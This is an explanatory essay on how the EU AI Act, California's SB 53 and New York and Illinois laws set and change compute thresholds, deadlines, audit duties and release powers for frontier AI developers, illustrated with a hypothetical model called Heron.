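The companies that signed the White House accord will write their own minimum standards and can change them whenever they like. A legislature can't revise a statute every time a new model comes out, so it has to decide what to fix in the text, what to let an agency change and what to leave to developers. The European Union and California have each set a numerical threshold that largely determines which models their rules cover, and both leave developers to write much of the rest.

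### Counting operations

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model. The EU's is 10^25 operations and California's is 10^26. A developer can estimate a model's total by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers also called weights) and by the number of tokens (pieces of words) the model trains on. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

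Suppose Heron has 1 trillion parameters and trains on 33 trillion tokens. Its training would take about 2 × 10^26 operations (6 × 10^12 × 3.3 × 10^13), which is twice California's threshold and twenty times the EU's. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

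Heron's developer can do this sum before training starts, and no later test result will change the answer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies on this by covering a developer that has begun training and intends to use that much computation. It also directs the officials who review the threshold to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. Checking from outside is harder, since many companies no longer publish the size of their models or how much data they used.

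These thresholds measure how much computation was used to train a model, but the danger comes from what the model can do. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match Heron after three years with about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models exceed the thresholds. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months. Changing the number can't solve both problems, because a higher threshold would exempt the ordinary models from the law but also miss more of the small, capable ones.

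New training methods also make the total computing harder to count. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. California counts the computing for this stage as well as for the original training run. A hypothetical sister model to Heron has the same 1 trillion parameters but only 13 trillion tokens of training data, so its original training run takes 7.8 × 10^25 operations. Writing 3 trillion tokens of attempts then takes about 0.6 × 10^25, and learning from them takes another 1.8 × 10^25. The new total is 10.2 × 10^25, just over California's threshold. If the developer left out the writing, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

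The most natural reading of the statute includes the writing, though the statute doesn't mention it separately. The example also shows that a model can cross a fixed threshold in the last stage of training, perhaps a few weeks before its release. Neither law counts the computation a model uses to answer questions, although a model that works on a problem for longer can often do more.

### Who may change the number

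In the EU, the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", and its developer then has extra duties to test it and reduce its risks. *Article 51*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule that it writes and that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can normally reject within three months. Developers would usually get at least that much warning.

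But the Commission has no deadline for reviewing the threshold. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review among that year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported that by April, experts and several governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The law that amended the AI Act in July opens with a long list of reasons, none of which mentions the threshold.

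California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. But the department can't change the definitions itself, so the 10^26 threshold stays until the legislature passes a new law. The EU, by contrast, has delegated the power to change its threshold but set no timetable for using it.

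California's threshold is probably easier to plan around, since a bill usually takes months to pass and most new Californian laws take effect the following January. The Commission can change the EU's threshold faster if it chooses to. Neither law limits a new threshold to models whose training starts after the change, unlike the American aviation rules, which broadly protect new aircraft designs from later changes in standards. If the threshold fell while Heron's sister model was in training, the developer would have to meet duties it had not planned for.

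### How a developer can object

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the EU's threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. Heron's developer can do the multiplication in advance, so it may have to give notice long before training ends.

The developer can argue in the same notice that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. It has to prove this, and the Commission rejects arguments that are too weak. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Its criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. This partly makes up for an outdated threshold, because the Commission can designate a small but capable model without waiting to amend the threshold.

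The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer that wants such a designation reconsidered to wait six months and give "objective, detailed and new reasons". The requirement for new reasons resembles the rule that lets American drug regulators withdraw an agreement on a trial, and it stops a company from repeating an argument it has already lost. But a company that releases a model every 45 days would release four more during the wait, so a successful request might concern a model that few people still use.

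### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code of Practice contains the EU's main rules on changing a safety framework. A company that signs it must review its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The company must send the update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The Code doesn't require the office to approve changes and sets no waiting period before they take effect.

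METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company following the Code and California's law might write. For each serious risk, the imaginary developer defines levels of danger and the safeguards for each, always including at least one level that its models haven't reached. This is close to the ASL-4 promise that Anthropic withdrew in March 2025, but less demanding, because the developer can describe the next level quite broadly and leave the exact tests until later.

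A Commission guideline quoted in METR's example could matter more for late changes. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large initial training run, and counts later versions built from that run as the same model. If a freeze lasted for the life of a model as the Commission defines it, Heron 1.1 would have to meet the same pass mark as Heron, and the developer could avoid that mark only by training a new model from scratch. The Code doesn't contain such a freeze, but the guideline already provides the definition one would need.

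### The deadline that moved six days before it arrived

The EU's clearest late change was to a different part of the AI Act, its rules for "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants and AI that acts as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. Most of the rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It did not postpone the duties on frontier models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes.

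The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, a maker of hiring software has to work out for itself how accurate or robust its product must be. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

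When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, with a final date in case they never were (Cooley, *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies*, 2025). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said this was "not about backing down from the rules" (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead, which was sensible because a company can plan for a date more easily than for an announcement that might come at any time.

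Lawmakers took a long time to pass the postponement. In February 2026 the technology industry's lobby group asked for a quick, separate law on it, to avoid a "compliance cliff" and take the time pressure off the rest of the debate, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026). Lawmakers kept everything in one package. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the Council, which represents the governments, promised on 13 May to accept Parliament's text. Parliament adopted it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The package became law on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

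### The companies that had already prepared

A company that had spent money to be ready by August gained little, while rivals that had waited could keep selling. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* that the proposal to delay was by itself creating legal uncertainty and slowing companies' spending on compliance. He also cited experts who think early movers gain an advantage, so the preparation may not have been wasted. Williams (2025), in *EU delays AI Act, sparking uncertainty & compliance concerns*, quoted Jane Smith of the software company ThoughtSpot, who complained that the delay "leaves everyone unclear about what to expect". But banks welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026).

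The longer-term problem is that one postponement leads companies to expect another. Suppose compliance costs a maker of hiring software €1 million if it starts now, or €600,000 if the deadline is postponed and it can wait for the standards. If it waits and the deadline holds, rushed work and lost sales cost it €3 million. Waiting makes financial sense only if the company thinks the chance of a postponement is above 83 per cent. Few companies would have been that confident in early 2025, but many probably were once the Commission had proposed a delay. In 2027 they will remember that the last deadline moved. Another postponement is plausible, since the standards bodies had published only one of the missing standards by October 2026.

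Critics disagreed about what the delay was for. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported that the head of the European consumer organisation BEUC called the Commission's proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". By contrast, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones this problem. If she is right, lawmakers used a late change to avoid deciding what the rules should require.

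The delay could also exempt some systems indefinitely, because the AI Act has a grace period for systems already on sale. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the rules begin, it can keep selling the same type without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Under the old deadline, a company that launched hiring software for private employers in October 2026 would have had to comply from the start. Now it may never have to, if the design stays the same. A company that sold a single copy as late as 1 December 2027 could get the same treatment.

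This grace period freezes the rules for a particular product, and it protects the seller's plans rather than the public. It would be of limited use to a frontier model developer, who changes the product far more often than a lift manufacturer does.

The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems meant to create sexual images of real people without their consent, and on systems that can foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, which gave companies about four months' notice. The same law gave companies sixteen more months to meet one set of existing duties. The difference seems reasonable, because it is much easier to stop offering a "nudification" app than to document and test a hiring system.

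### Three American states

California's SB 53 requires any developer to publish a report when it releases a frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Using the previous year's revenue makes the rule predictable but slow to cover fast-growing companies. A start-up whose revenue jumped from $400 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not need a framework until January 2028.

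The developer must state in its framework what will trigger an update, so it has to write down in advance at least some of its reasons for changing the rules. It has 30 days to publish and justify a "material modification", but the law does not define that term (DLA Piper, 2025), so the developer makes the first judgement about which changes count. Reinterpreting existing wording, as OpenAI did with its misalignment requirement, might not count.

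The 30 days also cause a problem at release, because a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a model. Readers could learn that day that Heron had passed, but not learn what standard it had passed until weeks later.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, but the final law doesn't. Illinois later became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers when it passed SB 315, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Fines under the New York law reach $1 million for a first violation, according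 to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| Law | Signed | Main duties begin | Yearly outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | From 2028 |

Each state gave developers at least three months between signing its law and enforcing it, and Illinois gave them well over a year to prepare for audits. Legislatures have been less effective at making developers give notice of changes to their own rules. The audits could help if auditors compare each release with the framework that applied when testing began. But if a company releases a model every 45 days, a yearly audit would cover about eight releases, most of them already replaced.

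### Who could stop a release

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in under 18 hours. The law doesn't give any official the power to block a model's release.

The European Commission has more power, although developers don't need its approval before a release. It can demand access to a model to test it, and rules published on EUR-Lex in 2026 require each demand to specify the technical means and a time limit. If the testing raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask for safeguards. Where necessary, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a company that refuses. The law therefore states in advance the grounds for intervening, which the American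 government had not done when it restricted Fable 5 in June.

In autumn 2026, the argument in the US Congress was partly about how hard it should be for the government to block a model. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress and objected that evaluators would need no licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

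There is a good case for involving a court, because a judge can ask for evidence and an official with a grudge against a company would have to produce some. Anthropic had particular reason to want this after the Commerce Department restricted its models in June without going to court first. But "imminent" is hard to apply to a model that nobody outside the company has used. If government testers thought there was a 15 per cent chance that Heron could help an amateur make a biological weapon, that could easily justify a delay, but the amateur would still need months to make one, so a judge might well find that no catastrophe was imminent.

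The draft also puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas Anthropic's policy once put it on the company. A bill could still require a judge's approval but demand less proof for a short pause. For instance, a court could delay a release for two weeks of testing on reasonable suspicion, and require stronger proof only for a longer delay.

### What a statute adds to a company's policy

Laws let people other than the developer set some parts of a safety standard. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anthropic can set its own threshold for new biological weapons at harm on the scale of COVID-19, but it can't change the law's figures, and its framework must still explain how it assesses risks of that smaller size. Lawmakers aren't always fully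 independent of developers, as Anthropic's draft bill shows, but when a company lobbies for a looser law, other people usually get to vote on it.

Developers still mostly set the standards that decide whether a particular model passes. In California, the developer chooses the tests, pass marks and safeguards, and the law then requires it to follow what it wrote. This may not constrain developers much, because a prosecutor would struggle to show that a company had exceeded a limit it never set. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

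Statutes do more to improve the record of changes. A large developer in California may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, although the law protects honest and reasonable mistakes. If it redacts part of a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator who doubted the reasons for a late change could therefore compare the public explanation with the withheld text, even after the company had replaced the model.

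None of this fixes a standard for a particular model. After Heron fails a test, its developer can loosen the pass mark if its framework permits, clear Heron under the new mark and release it the same day. This does not break SB 53 as long as the developer publishes the change on time and explains it honestly.
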